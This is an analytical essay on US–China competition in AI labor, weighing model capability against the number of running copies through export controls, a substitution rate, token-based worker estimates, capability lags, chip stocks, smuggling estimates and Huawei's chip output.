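# Quality versus quantity of AI labor in US–China competition

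## The question and how the chip debate raised it

AI labor is the work that AI models do, such as writing software, checking contracts, and looking for flaws in computer networks. A country's supply of it depends on how capable its models are and how many copies it can run at once. The United States and China compete on both. If one country has the stronger model and the other runs more copies, it isn't obvious which gets more done.

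Suppose a rival runs 1,000 copies of a model that solves 20% of a set of tasks, while the leader runs 200 copies of a model that solves 60%. Each copy attempts a different task from the set each day. The rival then solves about 200 tasks a day and the leader about 120, even though the rival's model is only a third as likely to succeed. But the rival also produces about 800 wrong answers a day, against the leader's 80, and someone has to sort the right answers from the wrong ones. If both countries instead care about a single task that only the stronger model can do, all 1,000 of the rival's copies fail, and adding 10,000 more wouldn't help.

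A copy, or instance, is one running process of a model, working on one task at a time. A company trains a model by using large amounts of data to adjust the model's billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to do work. Models read and write in tokens, units of text or other data that are often a short word or part of one. The inference capacity of a stock of chips is how much model output it can produce per day. A company pays for training once per model but pays for inference with every task.

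Training an AI model produces a file that is easy to move. Lennart Heim, an information scientist at the research institute RAND, said in a late-2024 ChinaTalk conversation, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, that training may take tens of thousands of chips, but the result is a few gigabytes or terabytes, and whoever gets hold of it can skip most of the expense of training. Developers of open-weight models publish the file, so anyone with the chips can run it. The research organization Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average. Developers can also improve a model without doing all the original work through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one. Chips are much harder to copy than models, which is a large part of why the number of running copies became a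 question in its own right.

### What the United States restricts

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and certain equipment for making advanced chips. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the rule as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on exporting technology to China. The department tightened the chip rules a year later because Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, had engineered products to fall just below the original performance limits. In the 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to hold back China's military modernization and surveillance, and argued that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons.

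Washington has since both eased and tightened its controls. In January 2026 it began reviewing license applications for some chips case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November it extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent through foreign data centers, as the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

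### From training to deployment

In the first years of the controls, people argued mostly about whether China could still train a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, recalled in the ChinaTalk conversation that two years earlier the participants had thought of AI progress mainly in terms of training. According to Heim, even frontier AI hardly came up in the 2022 discussions, and officials began to address it only in 2023.

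Reasoning models increased the computing capacity needed to serve users, because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer and each step uses tokens. Heim gave the example of a query that used to take one second and now takes ten. The chips are busy for all ten seconds, so a country that wants to serve the same number of users at the same speed needs roughly ten times the capacity. Heim also pointed to the newest restrictions, which covered high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Running a model is usually more demanding on memory than training one, so this measure probably limits deployment more than training, although Heim didn't think the government had given that as its motive.

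Miller argued that if the controls are about training, officials can say which dangerous application they want to prevent, but if they are about running a model for a million different purposes, the debate is about a country's productivity in general.

Venkat Somala, in *Ban the H20* (2025), made the same point as a criticism of US policy. Somala distinguished innovation (developing advanced capabilities) from diffusion (deploying them widely) and argued that Washington had targeted innovation by restricting training hardware, while inference was becoming important to both. Reasoning models use more inference per question. AI agents, which act over many steps with tools such as a web browser, use it continuously, and automated AI research needs it to run the AI researchers. On this view, inference capacity partly determines how strong a country's next model will be.

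However, Miller noted that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States in 2024, which is odd for a country short of them. Either the shortage was milder than outsiders believed or Chinese demand was weak. Weak demand would limit China's AI labor, because chips add to it only if there is work for them to do.

### Heim's argument and its forecasts

In April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans with its reasoning model R1, Heim argued for counting total capacity. Commentators were asking how export controls could be working if China still produced competitive models. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim answered that controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run.

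A country with few chips is like a manufacturer with few production lines. The manufacturer can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many units or try out several other products at the same time, and its cost per unit stays high because it spreads its fixed costs over less output. The country can set aside enough chips to train one excellent model, since even US companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training frontier models. But it lacks the capacity to support many leading companies, run many experiments or serve many users.

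Heim then asked readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues they have never met in person. With about ten times China's computing capacity, the United States could field about ten times as many. The accompanying chart, however, gives 77% for the United States and 12% for China, a ratio closer to six. The step from chips to employees works if the employees on both sides are about equally good. Heim expected them to be, predicting that China would "likely match" US model capabilities within the year.

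Whether that forecast held depends on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. DeepSeek-R1 had come within 5 points of the top US model there in February 2025, before Heim wrote, and US and Chinese models traded the lead several times after that. In March 2026 the best US model led by 39 points, or 2.7%. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the US model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, which is close to parity.

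The forecast failed on tests with right and wrong answers. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. The capability lag, the number of months the best Chinese model takes to match a level already reached by a US model, averaged seven months and never fell below four. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both scored about 145 in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 in April, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a similar lag the following spring, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026).

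Both results can be right. Either model gives good answers to many of the questions people ask chatbots, so voters see little difference on those questions. The lag shows up on harder work.

Heim also thought the controls might have more effect later, as training runs grew to hundreds of thousands of chips. This had not clearly happened by the spring of 2026. An eight-month lag is close to the earlier average, though the two organizations use different tests.

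The trade-off between the strength of AI models and the number of copies running matters even if the United States has both the stronger models and several times as many chips, because national totals don't determine which country has more copies working on a given job. A country can direct a large share of its capacity to one field, such as cyber operations, while its competitor spreads its own across the economy. A weaker model is also often smaller, so the same chips can run more copies of it. And every US government decision about chip sales changes the ratio between the two countries' chip supplies.

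### Strength or scale

In its May 2026 essay *2028*, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, makes a clear case for strength. It divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience (political stability through the economic transition). It ranks intelligence first because it expects the most capable models to bring the most consequential changes and because customers tend to choose the better model. Its main example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else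 had anything similar.

Anthropic sells access to frontier models and campaigns for tighter chip controls, so it has an interest in this ranking. But it concedes in the essay that if China builds near-frontier AI into its economy and security services faster, and wins users abroad with cheap subsidized systems, the resulting advantages could "overcome an intelligence deficit". One of the essay's two scenarios for 2028 roughly matches this, with Chinese models a few months behind and the balance of power still shifting toward China. So Anthropic doesn't hold that the stronger model wins on every kind of work.

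*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also puts the strength of models first and disputes the focus on national totals of computing power. It argues that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough computing power for at least one laboratory to match US capabilities. Heim and CSIS agree that a country with far fewer chips may still train a first-rate model, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions from this. Heim concludes that having such a model matters less than people think, while CSIS concludes that the national total is what people overrate.

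Those who put scale and adoption first have a different view of how AI produces power. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the United States as betting that frontier capability will become a strategic advantage nobody can overcome, and China as betting on rapid domestic adoption, low-cost models that are good enough for most purposes, exports, and the use of AI in factories and other physical systems. JPMorganChase finds a meaningful overall US lead but judges that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

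The Chinese bet reflects constraint as well as conviction. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical integration at once, and it traces this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to scarce computing power and capital. A country that can't lead at the frontier has good reason to decide that other kinds of progress matter too.

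People also mean different things by scale. Heim counts the copies that a country's chips could run, a measure that favors the United States. JPMorganChase looks at how widely companies and agencies use AI, where China may do better. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was counting copies when he told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* endorses that remark.

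### The substitution rate

Comparing strength with numbers requires an exchange rate. The substitution rate, *r*, is the number of copies of the weaker model needed to match one copy of the stronger model on a given kind of task. If the rival has *W* copies working on such tasks and the leader has *S*, the rival keeps up when *W*/*S* is at least *r*. In the example at the start, *W*/*S* is 1,000/200, or 5.

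On a long list of separate tasks, where only the number solved matters, *r* is 60/20, or 3. The rival has five copies for each of the leader's, so it solves more of them.

The answer changes if the work is one particular task. Suppose the weaker model has a 20% chance on every attempt, the attempts are independent, and a reliable verifier (a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person) picks out any correct answer. Four attempts then succeed at least once 59% of the time and five attempts 67% of the time, so it takes between four and five weak copies to match one strong copy's 60%. A rival with five weak copies for each strong one still barely keeps up. Without the verifier, it can't tell which of its five answers is correct.

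But a model also scores 20% if it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest. No number of copies is enough for those other tasks, so *r* is infinite. The two models have the same benchmark score, but they differ greatly in value to a country that plans to win by running more copies.

Some tasks fall between these cases, with an *r* that is finite but very large. If the stronger model succeeds half the time and the weaker one once in 1,000 attempts, it takes about 700 weak copies to match one strong copy, plus a verifier that can check 700 answers. At the other end, where one model succeeds 99% of the time and the other 98%, *r* is practically 1, and a lead in model strength gives almost no advantage.

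So the rate depends on the kind of task and the two models being compared, and there is no single figure for "Chinese AI" against "American AI". It also changes as the models change. With a capability lag of about eight months, a task that the weaker model can't do at all this spring may be one it can do occasionally by winter. From then on, the rival can make up the difference by running more copies, if it has enough chips.

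## How a stock of chips becomes a number of AI workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", each doing as much in a day as one person on tasks its models could already do. By comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees. The estimate is out of date because OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, but the method works for any company or country.

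The first step is to work out how many tokens the chips produce:

tokens per day = computing power for inference × utilization ÷ computation per token

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum that they reach in practice. The second step turns tokens into workers:

workers = tokens per day ÷ tokens that one person's working day takes

### Epoch's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch inferred from press reports that OpenAI had about as much computing power as 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. About 44% of that, or the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, ran models for users, and the rest trained models or ran experiments. An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, per second at 8-bit precision, so 480,000 could in theory do about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> a day. Chips running models for users fall far short of that maximum.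 Epoch assumed they achieve 5% to 30% of it, which gives around 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day.

To produce a token, a model does about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each active parameter. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token, often a small fraction of the total. Epoch guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would have taken 100 to 600 billion FLOP. On that estimate, OpenAI's chips could produce between 17 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

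Epoch also estimated the number from usage. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and business customers who connect their own software to the model might add another quarter. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Epoch saw some support for this estimate in Google's reported 35 trillion a day, but Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) later pointed out that Google's totals very likely include the tokens that models read as well as those they write.

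The number of tokens in a working day is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day by that gives 80 million workers. This assumes that one GPT-5 token equals one token of human thought. Epoch AI doubted that assumption, so it also used data from METR, which tests AI models on software tasks that take people a known amount of time. On a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI has the equivalent of 2.4 to 24 million workers.

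Epoch combined the two approaches into its median of 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a 750-fold range. An older method, which divides computing power by a guess at the computing power of a human brain, would give only about 100,000 workers on the same hardware. The absolute number is too uncertain to rely on, but a comparison between two countries is more reliable. If both run similar models on the same kind of work, the tokens per working day cancel out, and the ratio of their AI workers depends on chips and utilization.

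The estimate covers only work that the models could already do, because the figure for tokens per working day comes from tasks that GPT-5 could complete. So OpenAI couldn't have used its 7 million digital workers to fill 7 million jobs. GPT-5 might have done an hour of an engineer's debugging for $1 to $10 instead of $50 to $100, but the engineer's job includes other tasks that GPT-5 would have failed at any price. In the previous section's terms, the formula helps to estimate *W* and *S*, the numbers of copies on each side, but not the substitution rate *r*.

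### Copies and speed

A digital worker in this calculation is an amount of output per day, not a single copy of a model, because a copy can work faster than a person and doesn't stop after eight hours. At 35 tokens per second, which Epoch considers roughly the slowest speed users accept, one copy writes 3 million tokens in 24 hours. By the METR figures, that equals between 0.4 and 4 working days. Producing OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would take about 6 million such copies running at once.

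A company can use the same chips to run many slow copies of a model or fewer fast ones. To write a token, the chips must first read the model's parameters from memory, but if they process requests from many copies in a batch, they can use one reading for all of them. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that larger batches raise each chip's total output but typically make each user wait longer for each token. Running fewer, faster copies therefore produces less output in total.

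The speed of AI workers matters as well as their number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company will be able to run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed. On a long list of separate tasks, they would do about as much as 50 million copies thinking at human speed. But if a single problem takes 100 days of thought at human speed and each step depends on the last, a fast copy would finish it in two days, while human-speed copies would need 100 days no matter how many there were.

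For the same reason, a number of copies is hard to interpret without a speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as expecting "millions of instances" working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The same number of instances would do ten times as much work at the top of that range as at the bottom.

Speed also depends on what the copies are working with. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) put the worldwide number of copies at 6.8 million in March 2026 and argued that their output of code and documents could equal that of 68 to 680 million people. With ordinary desktop software, it found AI no faster than a person and sometimes slower. Agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps for the same task. Much of the time goes on waiting for windows and menus to load, so writing tokens faster helps little with this work,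 though running more copies still helps.

### Why a stronger model usually means fewer copies

Stronger models tend to have more active parameters, so each token takes more computation. They also tend to reason for longer, so each task takes more tokens. Both reduce the number of workers a stock of chips can support. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

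Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 allow a rough comparison of a Chinese and an American model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was then about as capable as GPT-5 had been the previous August. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 was clearly stronger and cost 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch guessed that about half of OpenAI's price was profit margin and that Moonshot was selling close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 cost nearly four times as much per token to run, and the same chips could generate nearly four times as many tokens with Kimi K2.6.

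The gap can be much wider. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that all AI chips shipped through 2027 would have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open-weight models.

But a country that wants work done cares about the cost of a finished task, which is

cost per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

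A stronger model can be cheaper by this measure even if each token costs more. Suppose it costs four times as much per token, uses 1 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. The weaker model uses 1.5 million tokens per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time. If a million of the weaker model's tokens cost one unit, a finished task costs 6.7 units with the stronger model and 7.5 with the weaker one. The stronger model gets more done on the same chips, although fewer copies of it fit on them. (The weaker model's figure also assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed, which isn't true of every task.)

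### Why processing power is a poor measure for agents

So far the calculation has treated processing power as the only limit. That is reasonable when a model reads its input, because it can process all the input tokens in parallel. But the model writes its output one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far (the KV cache). The processors are idle for much of this time while data arrives from memory.

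Agents make this worse because they work with so much text. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimated how much Kimi K2.6 could write on the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The answer depends heavily on how much the model has to read for each 1,000 tokens it writes:

| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Output of all the chips, tokens per second |
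|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens (typical of coding agents) | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens (a long agent session) | 500 million |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the top row to the bottom, with the same chips and the same model. If each copy runs at 35 tokens per second, the top row supports about 570 million copies and the bottom row about 14 million.

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for real agents. Epoch assumed that chips process the whole input from scratch for every request, but agents mostly reuse text that the chips have already processed and stored. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reported that stored prompts account for more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to many different models. This makes raw token totals, including China's, a poor guide to how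 much work AI is doing. Reusing stored text saves a lot of computation but takes up memory for as long as the agent might need the text. SemiAnalysis describes operators moving stored data between chips, or to slower memory, because the chips' own memory fills up. The links between chips then also limit the work.

In November 2026 Epoch published its Inference Performance Index to measure chips on this kind of work. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new tokens to process. According to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index accounts for processing power, memory size and speed, the connections between chips, and support for low-precision arithmetic. One GB300 counts as eight of Nvidia's previous-generation H200s, although the difference in raw processing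 power is much smaller.

Epoch AI applied the index to sales data and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. At the end of that period, Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the agent capacity but only 50% of the computing power, so a unit of computing power on Blackwell chips provided about 2.7 times as much agent capacity as a unit on other chips. A comparison of two countries in H100-equivalents will therefore understate the lead of the country with the newer chips, at least for agents.

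The index is a model of what the hardware could do. When Epoch checked it with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted output, and the index ignores differences in the quality of software. Direct measurements do point the same way. The testing company Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents and finds how many a system can serve per megawatt of electricity at a fixed speed. At 20 tokens per second, a rack of GB300s served 91,507 agents per megawatt, roughly 20 times as many as the H200, according to Forkast. (The ratio is larger than eight partly because it is per unit of power and not per chip.)

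Epoch expects the growth to slow. The move from the H200 to the GB300 was an unusually big step, and Epoch expects the next one, to Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, to multiply capacity per chip by only about 2.2.

### What a lag costs in chips

AI developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach the same level of performance, so a capability lag can be expressed as a number of chips. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games since 2023. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. It includes the number of tokens each model used as well as the price per token, so a model with a low price per token doesn't appear cheaper than it is if it uses many tokens.

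One example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% in January 2025 at 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports a calculation that puts the drop at 725-fold. This is an extreme case. At the average rate, the cost would fall about 47-fold in 18 months.

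Suppose a rival's best model matches the leader's best model from six months ago and costs as much to run as that model did then. The leader can now get the same performance for less, probably from a newer and smaller model. At a 13-fold decline per year, the cost falls by a factor of the square root of 13, or about 3.6, in six months. The rival therefore needs 3.6 times the leader's computing budget to do the same amount of work at that level. In general, a lag of *L* months multiplies the budget needed by 13<sup>*L*/12</sup>, which is 2.4 for four months and 5.5 for eight. If the rival also has fewer chips, the two disadvantages multiply.

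The conversion applies only to work that both sides' models can do, and 3.6 is the middle of a wide range. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that costs fell by 66% per quarter when a level of performance was new and by 32% two years later, so six months could correspond to a factor of 2.2 to 8.7. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold per year, which would make it 2.2 to 3.2. A rival that is only months behind works at levels that are still new, which is a reason to favor the upper end. However, Emberson and Roodman suggest that companies may charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. When that premium disappears, customers save money but the chips don't produce any more than before, so the upper end probably overstates how many extra chips the rival needs.

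Assuming that the rival pays the leader's old costs may also overstate what the rival pays. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which reached about the same level roughly eight months later, cost $4. These are prices per token, not per finished task, but they suggest that Moonshot had already made part of the saving.

The 13-fold figure applies to a customer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach the score, which few customers do. It also uses benchmark scores to measure useful work. Developers sometimes train models specifically for well-known tests, and a cheap model that matches an older one on a test may not match it in actual work. The figure is also based on only three years of data.

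There is also a risk of counting better hardware twice, because part of the fall in price comes from better chips, which a comparison in H100-equivalents already includes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold per year since 2023. Removing this growth leaves a price decline of about 8.7-fold per year, so a six-month lag is a disadvantage of 3.0-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

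## Where the United States and China stand in model strength and in scale

In late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Estimates of the US advantage in computing power range from about six-fold to 16-fold. China appears ahead on one measure of scale, the number of tokens its models process each day, but nobody publishes a US total to compare it with.

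### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A more recent Epoch comparison puts GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026). Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

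On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. This 18-point gap isn't directly comparable with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in the preceding weeks. Chinese models do slightly worse on some of the added tests, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up.

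The gap looks small on other measures. The best US model led by only 2.7% in the human preference ratings that Stanford reported for March 2026. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in mid-2026, a record low, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months.

The 2.7% gap in Arena ratings means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. It is also hard to compare with earlier figures. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) contrasts it with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but Arena ratings aren't percentages, so the older figures probably come from different tests.

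A lag in months is easier to interpret, but different ways of converting points into months give different answers. Epoch AI found a four-month lag for open-weight models, which corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more than eight months after GPT-5, and those two models were also about 8 points apart. At the frontier's average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

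Estimates of the lag differ because the frontier moves in jumps, and a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August and Gemini 3 Pro 153 in November, so Kimi K2.6 was eight months behind measured against GPT-5 and five measured against Gemini 3 Pro. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines, although this can hide a sudden change of pace.

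Government testers also disagree about the size of the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute's US counterpart put V4 Pro about eight months behind.

These tests mostly cover models that companies have released. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, warned in early 2026 that the gap may actually be widening because US companies have many unreleased models. An unreleased model adds to a country's AI labor only if its developer uses it internally, for example for research.

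For demanding work, six to eight months seems a reasonable estimate of the lag.

### How many chips each side has

The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours put the US advantage in AI computing power at roughly 16-fold in the autumn of 2026. The advantage appears smaller when measured by the number of chips.

In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made domestically or rented abroad the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion piece estimated how much computing power China's AI workloads needed and reached nearly the same number. The two analysts hadn't compared results beforehand, though the second acknowledges a good deal of guesswork.

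*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses Epoch's data to estimate that the main US cloud companies have about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022. That is 5.7 times China's 2.8 million, close to the ratio in RAND's chart from 2025.

More than a third of China's supply in the spring estimate was rented. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) helps to divide up the rest. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, which Epoch equates to a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. The legal and domestic supply was therefore about 1.2 million. Adding 0.7 million smuggled and 0.9 million rented gives 2.8 million, so the two organizations' estimates fit together fairly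 well. (Epoch puts smuggled chips at a third of China's total, apparently because it leaves out rented ones.)

Trade statistics offer some independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

In November 2026, ChinaTalk estimated with a new model that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's supply. They provided about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or a third, of the computing power that China can use to train the most advanced models. If that is roughly all the computing power China rents, its total supply is about 6 million H100-equivalents. That is twice the spring figure, though some of the increase may come from the change of method.

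A US stock 16 times as large would be nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. That is hard to believe, because the 20 million sold since 2022 and the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026 total less than half that, even including sales to the rest of the world. The 16-fold figure probably comes from a narrower count of Chinese chips. Epoch's data on chip ownership, for instance, leave out smuggled and rented chips.

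The rented share is the hardest to estimate because cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives only a wide range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The November 2026 US rule on remote access could reduce this supply.

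### What China makes itself

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output is equivalent to only 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6%. In December 2025, Chris McGuire reached a similar figure in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even though he assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026.

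Nvidia sells worldwide, and other Chinese companies make AI chips too, so this isn't quite a comparison of countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington estimated that the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage in computing power produced in 2026 if no chips reached China through exports or smuggling. The figure depends on whether one rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 8-bit or 4-bit precision.

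For 2024, the AI Futures Project had credited the United States with about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China with 15%. The estimates differ mainly in whether they compare stocks of chips or a single year's production:

| What the estimate compares | Period | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of the world's advanced AI chips (AI Futures Project) | 2024 | 5-fold |
| Chips of US cloud companies against China's whole supply, including rented chips | Early 2026 | about 6-fold |
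| AI computing power (80,000 Hours) | Autumn 2026 | 16-fold |
| One year's output, Nvidia against Huawei (Epoch AI) | 2026 | 26-fold |
| One year's output, with no exports or smuggling to China (IFP) | 2026 | 21- to 49-fold |

The gap in production is wider than the gap in stocks because American chips supply much of China's computing power, a share that 80,000 Hours expects to be about two-thirds by the end of 2027. These chips include more than a million graphics cards for gaming and design, which Chinese companies bought in 2026 because the cards fall just under the export limits.

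Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, tracks the construction of a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch judged a building operational once its structure was complete and satellite images showed its cooling fans turning. It then estimated the computing power from cooling capacity, company announcements and chip efficiency. The first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026 three were open, with a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power. Epoch expects 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of December and 141,000 in early 2028.

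By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest AI data center in August 2024 had 80,000 H100-equivalents. The record has doubled every seven months since, so Horinger is about two years behind it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese site, also in Inner Mongolia, with 123,000 H100-equivalents and plans to reach 388,000 in 2027. ByteDance may be using it.

### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

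Jensen Huang thinks the chip shortage matters much less than these numbers suggest. In an April 2026 interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Jensen Huang*, he argued that abundant energy "makes up for chips". AI work can be split across many processors, and China has plenty of electricity and, he said, data centers that stand empty but fully powered. When power is that cheap, wasting some of it matters little, so China can connect four or ten times as many chips made with an older process. Huang considers those chips about as good as Nvidia's Hopper generation.

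Huawei has built a system, the CloudMatrix 384, that links 384 of its Ascend chips and outperforms an Nvidia rack of 72 chips but uses four times the power (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, 2025).

Patel asked whether China can make enough chips for this, and Huang answered that Huawei had shipped "millions". Epoch's estimates of 800,000 chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026 total 2.3 million, which fits his claim. But the 2026 chips average about 0.6 H100-equivalents each. To match Nvidia's 2026 output, Huawei would have to make 39 million that year, 26 times Epoch's estimate.

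Power has little to do with this, because by a rough calculation China could run many times more chips than Huawei will make in 2026. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate Huawei's 2026 output would need less than 2 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis, cited by ChinaTalk, forecasts that the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity by the end of the year, and China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States.

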